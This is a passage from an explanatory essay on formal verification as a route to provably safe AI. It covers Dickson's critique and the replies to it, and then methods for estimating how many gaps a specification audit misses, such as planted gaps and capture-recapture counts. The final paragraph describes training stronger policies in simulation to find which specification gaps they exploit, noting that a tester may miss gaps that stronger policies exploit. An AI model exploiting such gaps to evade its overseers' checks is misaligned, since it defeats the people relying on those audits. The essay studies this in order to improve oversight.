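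Dickson also doubts that people can build the necessary models or fill them in. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even with a valid proof about a machine, somebody would have to inspect the physical machine to confirm that it is the one in the proof. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that such proposals require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". AI may greatly shorten that time, but the models have to exist before anyone can search them.

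One reply to Dickson is that nobody needs to simulate whole bodies. The actual proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can produce certain pathogens. This makes the proof far more realistic but leaves more room for edge cases, because a machine that provably can't make any of a hundred listed pathogens may still make one that isn't on the list.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both papers that Dickson criticises, replied in the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay that engineers can design systems so that verification is possible, instead of having to verify whatever they are given. He also reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, which has since happened. But he said he wanted to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, a more modest aim than proving that an AI's effects on the world are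 safe.

Another participant illustrated the difference with a database server. You can prove that your own program does what you want, but it is much harder to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server through a series of ordinary requests, because the proof would have to cover all the ways other systems can break. A search for edge cases has the same difficulty, and Dickson's critics have not resolved it. Their replies work best for closed systems with a clear definition of failure.

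### Measuring the search with planted gaps

A search that finds nothing would be more convincing if people knew how often such searches find existing gaps. To measure this, one team can delete or weaken desiderata in a specification and give it to a second team that doesn't know what changed. The share of these planted gaps that the second team finds is its recovery rate, r. Software engineers do the same when they deliberately add bugs to a program to evaluate its tests.

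Suppose people think there is a probability g that the real specification contains a gap, and the search finds nothing. The probability that a gap remains is

g(1 − r) / (1 − gr)

Suppose the probability g that the specification has a gap is 50% before the search. If the search finds nothing, g falls to 33% with a recovery rate of 50%, to 9% with a rate of 90%, and to 1% with a rate of 99%. The project needs to plant enough gaps to estimate the recovery rate precisely. If the search finds 45 of 50 planted gaps, the estimate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

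Planted gaps are probably easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of them. Real mistakes that people noticed late would make a better test. For example, a project could restore misstatements that *Formal Conjectures* has corrected and count how many its search finds. It would have to use recent corrections, since a model may have read the older ones during training.

Two teams can also search separately and compare the real gaps they find. If one finds 20, the other 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together they have found 23, so about two remain. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams use similar models, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

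Ammann's 2026 thesis cites one encouraging case in which a search found nothing. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The attackers were skilled and knew what would count as success. People who test a list of human desires have no such clear criterion, which is why they need to plant known gaps in the specification and see how many an audit recovers. The thesis sets no target for that number.

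A team can also use planting to measure each way an empty search can mislead. It could remove sound from the world model and see whether anyone notices, or plant a harm that only a specialist would recognise and see whether the judges reject it. To compare the tester with a stronger optimiser, the team could train policies of increasing strength on the faulty specification, in simulation, and record which gaps they exploit. If the tester finds nearly all the gaps that weak policies exploit but a smaller and smaller share of those that stronger policies exploit, its next empty search should not reassure anyone who plans to deploy a stronger policy.
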